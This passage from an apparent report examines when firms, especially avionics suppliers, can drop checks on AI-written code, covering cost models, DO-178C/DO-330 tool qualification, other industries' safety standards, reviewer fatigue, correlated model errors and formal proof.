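where S is the saving in engineers' time, V the cost of added checking, E the cost of extra evidence and legal work, and L the average loss from a serious defect that escapes. As before, p is the chance that a change contains such a defect and c is the share that the checks catch.

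In an example with made-up numbers, a bank and an avionics firm are considering the same tool, and 5% of its changes contain a serious defect. The bank's checks catch 99% of these defects, and each one they miss costs $50,000. The avionics firm's checks catch 99.99%, and each one they miss costs $10 million.

| Per change | Bank | Avionics firm | Avionics firm, a tenth of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
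| Saving, S | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Added checking, V | $100 | $300 | $300 |
| Evidence and legal cost, E | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Expected loss, p(1 − c)L | $25 | $50 | $5 |
| Net gain | +$275 | −$50 | −$5 |

The two firms make opposite decisions about a tool that is equally reliable for both. The avionics firm still refuses the tool after the vendor cuts its error rate from 5% to 0.5%. Even with an error-free tool, the firm would only break even, because checking and paperwork would use up the whole saving. An outsider following the firm's decisions might therefore conclude that AI had not become more reliable.

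The rule leaves out the defects that the firm's own engineers let through. A fair comparison would subtract the loss from those defects, and if that loss were more than $5 a change, the avionics firm should accept the improved tool. So refusing the tool is justified only if human-written code is already very good, as it is in aviation.

There is evidence that AI-generated code takes extra work to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in that answer.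 For aircraft software, where checking already often costs more than writing, V could be much higher.

The bank's decision is nearly as uninformative as the avionics firm's. After paying for the added checking, the bank has $300 left per change, so it would adopt the tool if the expected loss per change were below $300. With the bank's checks, the loss reaches that level only when 60% of the tool's changes contain a serious defect. In practice, repairing so many defects would use up the saving long before then. Still, the bank would adopt a tool several times worse than this one, so an outsider who knows only that it has adopted a tool can't tell whether the tool is this good or much worse.

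### Why a dropped check is the best evidence

The bank's decision is more informative when it considers dropping the added review, which costs $100 a change. Suppose the remaining checks would catch only 90% of serious defects. At a defect rate of 5%, the expected loss per change would rise from $25 to $250, so the bank would lose $225 to save $100 and should keep the review. Dropping it makes sense only if fewer than about 2.2% of changes contain a serious defect. Someone who knew the bank's costs could therefore infer an upper limit on the defect rate of 60% if the bank adopted the tool, and of about 2.2% if it also dropped the review. Strict checks make up for a poor tool, so a firm has to care about the tool's own error rate when it considers dropping one of those checks.

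The same reasoning gives a rough ranking of what firms do, with the most informative act first.

| What the firm does | What an outsider can infer | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the tool and deliberately drops a check | People who see the defect records think the tool rarely makes serious mistakes | A different check took over, or others would pay for failures |
| Tries the tool, could keep it, and refuses | The tool isn't worth its full cost to this firm | Small savings, slow reviews or a poor fit with existing work |
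| Adopts the tool and keeps every check | The tool probably saves more than the checking costs | Good checks that make up for a poor tool, or managers' targets |
| Refuses because a rule or contract forbids it | Almost nothing about the tool | The rule |

A firm's decision is evidence that an AI tool is reliable only if firms make that decision more often with a reliable tool than with an unreliable one. Suppose 90% of banks would adopt a reliable tool and 60% would adopt an unreliable one, provided they could keep their checks. Someone who began with even odds that the tool was reliable should raise the probability to 60% on hearing that a bank had adopted it. If 30% of banks would drop a review for a reliable tool but only 3% for an unreliable one, a dropped review should raise it to 91%. A firm that is banned from using AI refuses either way, so its refusal isn't evidence about reliability.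 Adoption with checks and voluntary refusal are harder to rank. Voluntary refusal is probably the stronger evidence in 2026, because most software firms now use these tools and refusal is more surprising, but only if the firm tried the tool. Outsiders can't tell such a firm from one that never considered AI.

All of this assumes that somebody decided to drop the check, but often nobody did. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites March 2026 data showing that the number of changes merged without review had risen by 31.3%. He stresses that nobody chose this. Reviewers couldn't keep up, developers merged unread code, and people got used to it. The same data showed the rate of defects per developer rising from 9% to 54%, so it would be a mistake to infer that reviewers stopped reading because the code was good.

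Other figures are also consistent with drift. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that AI agents had written. About 61% had no recorded review, automated reviewers alone handled 23%, and people visibly took part in 16%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per line had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of its early 2024 level on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on changes without it. Some of the второй group may have involved undetected AI use, but a fall in both groups looks more like the result of tired or busy reviewers than of a considered judgement about AI. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on agents to review the code those agents had written, and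 only 14% had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

Sometimes a firm or programmer appears to have dropped a check but has replaced it with another. The programmer Robert C. Martin, author of *Clean Code*, said in July 2026 that he no longer read any of the code his agents wrote. He relied instead on tests, quality metrics and mutation testing, in which a program plants errors to see whether the tests catch them. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) discusses this approach and adds that Martin has since retreated from part of it, and that human review never caught every defect. Martin's new checks may catch more than his reading did. In that case his decision shows confidence in the tests, and he might use them just as readily with a much worse agent.

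The clearest deliberate decisions come from the companies that make the tools. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code and that the team has publicly said nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. The team made that choice openly and knows its tool better than any customer could. But Anthropic can fix a faulty release quickly and earns money when other companies follow its example, so its risks and incentives are very different from a pump maker's. The most informative decision would come from a firm that would suffer severely from a failure, gains nothing from promoting AI, and removes a check after studying its own defect records. In aviation, such a firm would also have to persuade the certification authority, so an outsider would have two informed judgements to consider.

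## Qualifying a tool so that its output need not be checked

An aircraft supplier can't stop checking a tool's output until it has collected evidence that the tool can replace the check and the certification authority has accepted that evidence. This process is called tool qualification. In effect, the supplier accepts that its checks will catch fewer defects because it has evidence that the tool makes few mistakes.

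Under DO-178C, a qualified tool should provide "confidence at least equivalent to that of the processes" that it eliminates, reduces or automates, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a guide from a maker of testing tools. The tool doesn't have to be perfect, because those processes are largely people reading documents and code, and people miss things.

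### When a firm has to qualify a tool

Whether a firm must qualify a tool depends on how it uses and checks the tool's output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from a user group of the two organisations that publish DO-178C, describes three cases in which a tool needs no qualification. In the first, the firm doesn't use the tool to meet any of the standard's objectives. In the second, the tool could insert an error, but engineers verify its output independently of it. In the third, the tool could only miss errors, and somebody independently does the work it was meant to save. The firm has to qualify the tool in every other case.

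Suppose an aircraft has two airspeed sensors, and under a low-level requirement the software must ignore both if their readings differ by more than 15 knots for a full second. A language model writes the function. If engineers review the code against the requirement and test it to MC/DC, as they would a colleague's, the model needs no qualification, even at level A, but if they skip the review because the model usually gets such functions right, the model must be qualified.

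The same principle applies to compilers, which translate source code into the instructions that a processor runs. A faulty compiler can put an error into a correct program, but the Forum notes that typical aerospace projects leave their compilers unqualified because engineers test the compiled program anyway. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a paper on AI tools for software that controls physical machines, argues that firms should use qualified compilers for safety-critical code. It also argues that AI code generation would need the strictest category of qualification because the code might be buggy. For aircraft, AI code generation would need that category only if a firm used it to write level A code and then stopped verifying the code.

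### Three criteria and five levels

When a firm needs to qualify a tool, the amount of evidence required depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the integrity level of the software. DO-178C classifies the tool under one of three criteria, then combines that with the software's level to give a tool qualification level (TQL) from 1 (most demanding) to 5. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, lists the combinations.

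| Criterion | What the tool could do | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insert an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Miss an error, where the firm also drops other checks because of the tool's result | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Either criterion 2 or criterion 3 can apply to the same tool, depending on how the firm uses it. If a firm uses an analyser that detects divisions by zero only to replace a reviewer who looked for the same error, criterion 3 applies. If the firm also cuts back its tests with abnormal inputs, on the grounds that the analyser has ruled out a crash, criterion 2 applies. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that DO-178C relies on several successive filters to catch errors, and that a firm claiming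 the larger credit under criterion 2 removes one of them.

The evidence follows DO-330. The Forum counts 14 objectives at TQL-5, and the tool can remain a black box. The firm writes down what it needs the tool to do in its own process, and reviews whether that description is complete and relevant to the check it wants to drop. It installs the tool where its engineers will use it and tests it against the description. It also has to test whether the tool meets needs that the description left out. It then analyses the tool's known problems and keeps the version under control. Pothon stresses that a firm can do all this without data from the vendor.

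At TQL-4, the evidence must also include requirements covering everything the tool does, a description of its architecture, and proof that it meets those requirements. TQL-1 has 76 objectives, and the tool's developer has to write requirements, design, code and tests, and measure coverage. Pothon considers the effort comparable to that for the flight software itself. The Forum for Aeronautical Software confirms that, from TQL-4 up to TQL-1, the tools used to build the tool also need qualification if nobody verifies their output.

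A firm can also use its experience with a tool to justify a higher qualification level. Pothon describes a firm that qualifies a checking tool at TQL-5 and records how the tool performs. If the records show over time that a later verification step never finds an error the tool missed, the firm can propose to move the tool up to TQL-4 and drop the redundant step. Such a decision would give outsiders unusually good evidence of the tool's reliability.

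### How other industries grade tools

Under ISO 26262, carmakers and their suppliers reach a similar result by a different method. A firm asks whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one. If it could, the firm judges how likely its own process is to prevent or catch that error. High confidence gives tool confidence level 1 (TCL1), which needs no qualification. Medium confidence gives TCL2, and anything lower gives TCL3. To qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, the firm can use evidence of past use, an assessment of the vendor's development process, validation tests, or evidence that the vendor followed a safety standard. For the most critical parts, ISO 26262 recommends the last two most strongly.

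The same AI coding tool could therefore be TCL1 at a supplier with good reviews and TCL3 at one that skips them. The tool's error rate does not affect the classification.

IEC 61508 classifies tools by how they can affect the running program. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can end up in it. T2 tools help test or verify the program, so they can miss a fault but can't create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce something that contributes to the program. An editor with an AI assistant that fills in whole functions would presumably move from T1 to T3. A firm needs evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification, but if there is none, it may instead take effective measures against the failures that a tool fault could cause. The firm must qualify each new version, although evidence from the old version can count towards this.

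Medical device makers face looser rules on tools. IEC 62304 has no equivalent of TQLs. It requires makers of the more critical software to keep their development tools under configuration control, and its other requirements mainly concern the software itself. The FDA's guidance on computer software assurance, finalized in September 2025, is sometimes misread as covering AI-written device code. It covers software that runs production lines and quality systems, and recommends that manufacturers match their testing to the harm a failure could do. The guidance applies to an AI-written script that checks the calibration of infusion pumps on the factory line. If an AI tool writes the pump's dose check, that code is part of the device, and the maker has to verify and validate it under the FDA's design rules.

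### What qualified code generators had to prove

A few code generators have passed qualification at the top level, and they are the closest precedent for AI that writes code. Pothon calls automatic code generators the principal and perhaps only example of tools under criterion 1. The best known is KCG, part of SCADE, which Airbus has used for flight controls and Ansys now sells. An engineer draws a control function as a diagram of connected blocks, and KCG turns the diagram into C code.

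The diagrams are based on Lustre, a programming language that French researchers presented in 1987 with a precise mathematical meaning. Each valid diagram has exactly one correct behaviour, so the C code either matches it or doesn't. KCG had reached level A qualification, under the older DO-178B, by the early 2000s, roughly fifteen years after Lustre appeared. Much of that time went into turning a research language into a product, so the qualification itself must have taken far less, but it was still a lot of work. When the developers later rewrote the generator in the programming language OCaml, they had to build their own tool to measure MC/DC coverage of OCaml programs.

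Qualification has been hard even for tools with a solid mathematical basis. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes how contractors simulated the qualification of two analysis tools, Java PathFinder and CodeHawk, between 2014 and 2016. NASA paid for the study because firms had rarely put such tools through qualification. The work produced sample paperwork for others to copy but did not qualify either tool.

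Pothon sets out what the developer of a code generator has to show. The tool's requirements must define every rule by which it translates a model into source code. Reviewers verify that the rules are correct, and testers verify that the generator implements them. The firm can then drop some, but not all, of the checks on each new piece of software.

| Check on the software | With a qualified code generator |
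|---|---|
| Reviewing the source code against the model, the design and the coding standards | Dropped |
| Tracing the source code to the model | Dropped, but engineers confirm that every model file went through the generator |
| Worst-case running time and stack memory | Kept |
| Testing the compiled program against the low-level requirements | Kept, replaced by tests of the requirements behind the model, or replaced by one-off tests on representative models |
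| Reviewing the model itself | Kept |
| Testing against the high-level requirements | Kept |

Pothon sums up what qualifying a code generator establishes as "What is in the model is in the code". The generator doesn't detect errors in the model itself, so the checks that guard against bad requirements stay. Rushby attributes essentially all flight software failures to bad requirements, so the dropped checks, which compare the code with the model, guard against a kind of mistake that has rarely caused trouble in service.

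### A language model as the code generator

If an avionics supplier wants a language model to write level A source code from low-level requirements in English, and to stop reviewing the result, the model falls under criterion 1 at TQL-1, as KCG does.

The supplier would first have to write down what it needs from the tool. "Turn each requirement into correct code" is nearly impossible to test, because English has no fixed meaning against which to compare the code. The supplier could narrow the task by allowing only short functions, one programming language and requirements that follow a strict template. The more precisely it defines the template, the more the task resembles SCADE's, and at some point a conventional code generator would do the job better. Still, a narrower task would help, and this demand is difficult but not hopeless.

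Qualification requires knowing a tool's limits, which is a bigger problem for language models. At the higher levels, the tool's requirements must identify how it can fail and define how it responds, so that it stops or reports an error instead of producing wrong output. KCG can reject a diagram that breaks Lustre's rules, but a language model given an ambiguous requirement usually writes plausible code for one of the readings. At every TQL, the firm must also analyse the tool's known problems. For ordinary tools it starts from the vendor's bug list, but AI companies publish average scores, which don't identify which requests a model will get wrong.

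In Pothon's division of labour for commercial tools, the vendor carries out all the objectives for developing the tool and verifying it against its requirements. An AI company's development records would have to include requirements that explain the model's behaviour, and a design that traces to them, for a model it trained on a vast body of text. The recursive demand would be even harder to meet, because training runs on layers of software and companies now use other models to write and grade some of the training material. Each of these programs and models could need qualification or independent verification of its output.

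An assessor would learn very little from test coverage. The program that runs a language model is fairly small and consists mostly of repeated arithmetic, so one request can execute nearly all of it. Engineers might reach full MC/DC on that program and learn almost nothing about the billions of numerical weights that determine which code comes out. ISO/IEC's (2024) technical report on AI and functional safety similarly says that engineers can systematically review the software libraries underneath a neural network by existing methods, while the deep learning models themselves are more likely to fall in its classes for AI that existing standards can't fully cover, or can't cover at all.

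Once qualified, the model has to stay the same. When a conventional vendor changes one translation rule, it can often show that the others still work as before. When an AI company retrains a model, every weight may change, so no part of the old evidence is obviously still valid. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* urges regulators to look for lighter ways to requalify new versions. A supplier can also avoid the problem by downloading an open-weight model and keeping the files, but then it misses later improvements. A new version creates work even for a firm that checks all the output, because EASA lists it among the changes that a firm should consider when it analyses the impact of modifying approved software.

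The outlook is better for a model that only reviews code. If the supplier let it replace one human check, it would fall under criterion 3 at TQL-5, where development records aren't needed. The supplier would still need a testable requirement, such as that the tool reports every division whose divisor could be zero. A conventional analyser can meet this requirement by reporting every division that it can't prove safe, though some of these will be false alarms. A language model can't guarantee the same. If it were only required to find 95% of these divisions, somebody would have to check all of the code to find the other 5%. The model would therefore save checking only if it found every error of some well-defined type.

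The supplier also couldn't have a model write the code and then take credit for that model's review of it. Pothon explains that when tools both produce and verify an output, the firm has to prevent a single error from affecting both functions. Two requests to one model share all of its weights, so a flaw in them could affect both the code and the review.

### Is randomness the obstacle?

Engineers often say, more simply, that a language model can't qualify because it is random. Charrier (2026) argues this in *AI-Based Tooling*, slides for a June workshop of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. Charrier works for Wind River, whose products include operating systems for aircraft. He describes AI results as always approximate and probabilistic, which doesn't really fit the predictability that qualification processes expect, and concludes that a human has to stay in the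 loop until the standard changes.

But a firm can remove the randomness. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The firm can set the software to always take the most likely piece. Small differences in arithmetic between runs can still change the output, but a firm that runs a frozen copy of the model on its own machines and controls the order of the arithmetic can get the same code every time. The old standard, DO-178B, limited qualification to deterministic tools, but the FAA's guidance on applying it allowed for tools whose output varied, if the firm could show that the variation did no harm and establish that the output was correct.

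A frozen model would still be unpredictable on new requests. Charrier's other concerns, about training, error rates and whether anyone can explain the tool's decisions, come closer to this problem. Suppose the model writes a correct function for the airspeed requirement a thousand times in a row, and then an engineer changes "differ by more than 15 knots" to "disagree by over 15 knots". The model might now subtract the second reading from the first without taking the absolute value, so the function misses every case in which the second sensor reads higher. It would make the same mistake every time it was given the new wording, and the thousand earlier successes would not have revealed it because they tested only the original wording.

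KCG's developers don't face this problem because the generator follows a finite set of rules. They can test each rule, and combinations of rules, on groups of models that the generator handles in the same way, which gives them good reason to expect it to handle new models in those groups correctly too. Nobody knows how to divide English requirements into groups that a language model is certain to handle in the same way. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* suggests checking that the code stays correct when the wording changes slightly. This would reveal some problems, but it covers only a sample of the possibilities.

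Sampling might still be enough to show that a model matches people. DO-178C's stated aim is equivalence with the process that the tool replaces, so the size of the sample depends on how good that process is. If human writing and review leave a serious error in one function in 1,000, the arithmetic used for failure-free hours gives a sample of 3,000. That many consecutive correct functions from the model, without any review, would show with 95% confidence that it does at least as well. For a program of 5,000 functions, that could just about be worth doing. If the human process leaves only one error in 100,000 functions, the sample grows to 300,000, or sixty such programs. The result also covers only requests like those in the sample, so success on cabin-pressure software would be much weaker evidence about engine control.

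DO-330 does not offer this statistical route at TQL-1. A supplier could in theory propose it to EASA as an alternative means of compliance, but EASA would have to accept a percentage, and the field's standard deliberately avoids failure rates for software. This seems to be a larger obstacle than the models' randomness, and better models alone wouldn't remove it.

### The rules for AI tools in 2026

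Regulators are beginning to address AI tools directly. In a paper presented to the directors general of civil aviation of Asia and the Pacific in September 2026, EASA (2026) proposes that the rules for each part of aviation should use risk to decide which AI-based tools need qualification. A tool may not need it if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. A firm that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

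This position paper is not binding, but it applies the existing principle to AI without adding a special burden or a ban. The word "fully" could be hard to satisfy. The paper also warns that, for AI systems in general, simply placing a human in the loop is not enough. A reviewer who skims a thousand lines from a coding agent and approves them has probably not verified them in EASA's sense.

EASA's rulemaking has so far concentrated on AI in aircraft and aviation operations. Its first proposed regulation, published in November 2025, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March, that EASA had not yet published its responses in September, and that a second proposal for individual areas of aviation will follow. A tool that helps engineers work through certification requirements was among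 ten finalists in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September, which shows interest but is not an approval.

In June EASA also released Proposed Issue 3 of its Concept Paper on AI, with comments open until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It is the last issue planned under the current roadmap, and it adds reinforcement learning (training by reward), symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters, reports that language models are in scope and that EASA does not regard the paper as definitive guidance. The concept paper is a better guide to what EASA will ask of AI on board than to whether a supplier may stop reviewing AI-written code.

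Outside aviation, the most relevant text is ISO/IEC 22440, a draft standard on functional safety and AI. *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of its first part from the German standards body DIN, includes AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions. Slides from the same June workshop, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, list an Appendix C on how to classify and qualify AI tools. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period for the committee draft of a companion part with worked examples closed on 11 April. Committee drafts circulate mainly among the experts who write them, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the appendix will give firms a practical way to drop a check or only describe the difficulties.

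The technical report that ISO/IEC published in 2024 classifies AI by how firms use it and by how well existing methods can cover it. It separates AI that firms use only during development from AI that works inside a safety function. The report sets no requirements, as the testing company Nemko points out. Its stated purpose is to fill a gap, since mature safety standards don't deal with AI and some forbid it. Even when finished, ISO/IEC 22440 would be a technical specification for use alongside standards such as IEC 61508, and avionics suppliers would still work to DO-330.

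No company or authority appears to have announced the qualification of a language model under DO-330 at any level, or under the equivalent rules for cars and industrial controls. Under DO-330, a firm qualifies a tool for use on a particular system and submits the evidence to the authority, not to a public register, so a supplier could have qualified a narrow AI checking tool without outsiders knowing. But a vendor with the first qualified language model would have good reason to advertise it, and in June Charrier was still asking whether a language model could be qualified at all.

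That absence is not a judgment of how well AI writes code. DO-178C has no procedure for qualifying programmers either. The engineers who write level A code are fallible, so the standard requires somebody else to review, trace and test what they write. A language model whose output goes through the same steps has the same standing as a new colleague or an unqualified compiler, so nobody has had to judge its reliability.

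An avionics supplier has to qualify a tool only if it wants to skip a check, so tool qualification can't be its reason for keeping AI out of its code.

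## Checking AI-written code instead of trusting the tool

An avionics supplier that checks everything an unqualified language model writes is in effect treating the code as a draft from an unknown author. Its engineers can't ask the author what it meant and have no track record to rely on, so they have to judge the code itself. Suppliers already do something similar when they take over old code with incomplete records and have to rebuild the evidence for it.

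The safety of this route depends almost entirely on c, the share of serious defects that the checks catch. Some checks catch an AI's mistakes better than others.

### Which mistakes each check catches

The airspeed requirement from the previous section is a convenient test case. The software must ignore both sensors if their readings differ by more than 15 knots for a full second.

| Check | How it works | AI mistakes it tends to catch | AI mistakes it tends to miss |
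|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review | Another engineer compares the code with the requirement | Misread requirements, code with no clear purpose | Small errors in long, tidy changes |
| Static analysis | A program examines the code without running it | Divisions by zero, memory overruns, broken coding rules | A wrong limit, or logic that runs smoothly and does the wrong thing |
| Requirement-based tests with structural coverage | Engineers derive tests from the requirement, then measure which code the tests exercised | Wrong results on the tested inputs, extra branches | Wrong results on other inputs, missing requirements |
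| Proof | A program checks that the code meets a formal specification on every input | Any departure from the specification | Errors in the specification itself |

Compilers catch the crudest AI mistakes before later checks begin. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written verified code, includes a case in which OpenAI's o4-mini called a function that doesn't exist, an error that a compiler rejects at once. Logic errors are much harder to detect. If the model writes 50 knots instead of 15, the program runs without errors and a static analyser reports nothing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) makes the same point about security flaws, explaining that logic bugs break the implicit rules for how software should behave and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and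 the simplest worked best.

Human review is the traditional defence against logic errors, but it misses many of them. In a 2001 summary of the evidence, Barry Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that peer review catches about 60% of defects. That figure comes from human-written code in ordinary projects, and the independent reviews in aviation probably catch more.

### Decisions that nobody wrote down

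The airspeed requirement doesn't specify what the software should output while it ignores both sensors. Code written by a model has to do something in that case, and might well keep outputting the last valid reading.

DO-178C calls a choice like this a derived requirement, meaning one that engineers add during development and that either can't be traced to a higher-level requirement or goes beyond it. Engineers may add them, but they have to record them, justify them and pass them to the people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft system. That last step matters because a choice that looks sensible to a programmer can be dangerous in flight. Here the safety engineers would probably object, because the pilots would see a normal-looking airspeed reading that had frozen.

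If the model doesn't flag its choice, nobody sends it to the safety engineers. Tests written from the requirement check that the software ignores both sensors, and they pass. Code coverage doesn't reveal the problem either, because every test that triggers the disagreement runs the line that keeps the last reading, so that line counts as covered.

Coverage does expose silent decisions that add a branch. Suppose the model added a branch that skips the comparison on the ground, where airspeed readings are unreliable. Engineers writing tests from the requirement would have no reason to put the aircraft on the ground, so the branch would show up as untested. They would then have to remove it or write a requirement for it, since, as Zietsman notes, code without a requirement is a certification finding even if it works.

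Human programmers make unstated decisions too. But someone with ten years in avionics is more likely to know that a frozen airspeed reading is dangerous, and a colleague can ask her about her decision a month later.

A firm can ask the model to list the choices it made. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in FORGE, an experimental system that generates and verifies Java code for safety controllers. The last of its five prompts asks the model to list any defaults it invented and any ambiguities it found. A separate check flags every public part of the code that the model hasn't linked to a requirement. Both measures depend on the model's account of its own code. The link check would miss the line that keeps the last reading, because that line would be inside a function correctly linked to the airspeed requirement.

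### When one model writes both the code and the tests

"Differ by more than 15 knots for a full second" could mean one uninterrupted second or a total of one second since take-off. Under the second reading, a few brief, harmless differences would eventually add up and make the aircraft discard good sensors. A model that uses the wrong reading when it writes the code may well use it again when it writes the tests, and the tests will then pass.

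John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment is the classic evidence that programmers share mistakes even when they work separately. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. The versions failed on average only about 700 times in a million inputs, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Some of the shared faults were subtle. For example, some programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer at a computer's limited precision.

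Those students had different teachers and never saw one another's code. There is no such separation when one model writes both the code and the tests. Using a second company's model for the tests helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were especially correlated among the more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

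In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), Dong Huang and colleagues asked 11 models to write tests for both correct and faulty code. On real-world examples, the tests that models wrote after seeing faulty code were 47% worse at detecting bugs. The models apparently treated the code as a guide to what it should do. Adding a plain-language description of the intended behaviour improved bug detection by 34%. The models are old by now, but the remedy is easy to apply. Whoever writes the tests, person or model, should work from the requirement without seeing the code.

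Ignoring this can greatly increase the number of defects that reach the product. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that review catches 60% of serious defects and tests catch 90% of the rest. Of 100 defects, four escape. Then suppose that 20 of the 100 are misread requirements, and that the model repeats every misreading in its tests. The tests catch none of those 20, so the eight that get past review escape, along with about three of the other 80. Roughly 11 defects reach the product instead of four, and the test report looks the same in both cases.

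### Reviewers and rare mistakes

Much therefore depends on human reviewers, who have more to read than they used to. In 2025, Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more changes than teams with low adoption. Their average change was 154% larger, and their reviews took 91% longer.

These figures measure effort and don't show how many defects reviewers missed. A study of code reviews at Cisco, published in 2006 by the review-tool company SmartBear, found that when reviewers read faster than about 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects than average in 87% of cases. A coding agent can produce 450 lines in a few minutes.

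Reviewers may also miss a larger share of defects as the code gets better. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools among other objects in images that resembled luggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The effect may be smaller in code review, which is a different task, but reviewers who have approved 200 good changes in a row are unlikely to read the next one as suspiciously as the first.

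If so, p and c don't change independently. In the earlier example, the pump maker with the error-prone tool and strict checks could end up in the other maker's position because its tool improved and its reviewers became less strict, without its pumps being any safer.

A firm can measure how many defects its reviewers catch. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the scanner feed to keep screeners alert and to see what they miss. A software firm could plant known defects among real changes in the same way. If reviewers find 45 of 50, their catch rate is around 90%, at least for defects like the planted ones.

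### How a proof works

With proof, part of the checking no longer depends on a human reviewer, who may be tired. An engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, and a program checks that the code meets it for every possible input.

Dafny is a programming language with such a checker built in. Here is the comparison from the airspeed function in Dafny, with a mistake that a model could plausibly make:

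```
method Disagree(a: int, b: int) returns (d: bool)
  ensures d <==> (a - b > 15 || b - a > 15)
{
  d := a - b > 15;
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. It requires the answer `d` to be true exactly when one reading exceeds the other by more than 15. The last line of code only checks whether the first reading is higher. With readings of 100 and 120 it computes −20, which is not more than 15, and answers that the sensors agree. The specification demands the opposite, so Dafny rejects the program. A corrected version would be:

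```
  if a > b { d := a - b > 15; } else { d := b - a > 15; }
```

The proof has two cases. If `a` is greater than `b`, then `b - a` is negative and can't exceed 15, so the specification reduces to `a - b > 15`, which is what the code computes. Otherwise `a - b` is zero or negative, so the specification reduces to `b - a > 15`, which is again what the code computes. Every pair of readings falls into one case or the other, so no test could find a counterexample.

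Dafny finds a proof this short by itself. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that for longer programs, users often have to add hints that few developers know how to write. In CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, the proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler itself.

Language models are well suited to writing those hints and proofs because mistakes in them do no harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that if a model invents a false step, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small conventional program. This approach also fits the qualification rules. DO-333, a companion to DO-178C, lets suppliers use formal methods to produce certification evidence, and NASA notes that they generally have to qualify the tools that produce it. The supplier would qualify the checker, and the model that wrote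 the proof would not need to be reliable.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs took too much work for almost everyone. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), CompCert took about three person-years. The operating-system kernel seL4, which engineers verified in 2009, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The work took a few weeks.

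Developers use fuzz tests to run a library on huge numbers of random inputs and see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how a team turned the expected outcome of 239 such tests into formal properties of the compiled programs. Claude wrote the proofs and the checker Rocq verified them. The proofs establish that each program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, whereas a fuzz test covers only the inputs tried.

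The guarantee has important limits for a pump. It covers only the chosen entry points, and it applies only to a model of a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. It does not exclude other bugs. A dose check that started the motor at ten times the limit without crashing would satisfy the guarantee unless a test contained an assertion about the dose. The method also doesn't always succeed, and Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove.

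The comparison with seL4 therefore needs care. Claude produced 900 times as many lines of proof in a tiny fraction of the time, but AI-written proofs can be very long-winded, and seL4's proof establishes much more, because it shows that the kernel meets a full description of its behaviour. Claude also did some work of this stronger kind. The Russian news site OpenNET (2026) reports that it proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. Having an existing standard to check against helped. OpenNET adds that along the way Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, which is probably the most immediately useful result.

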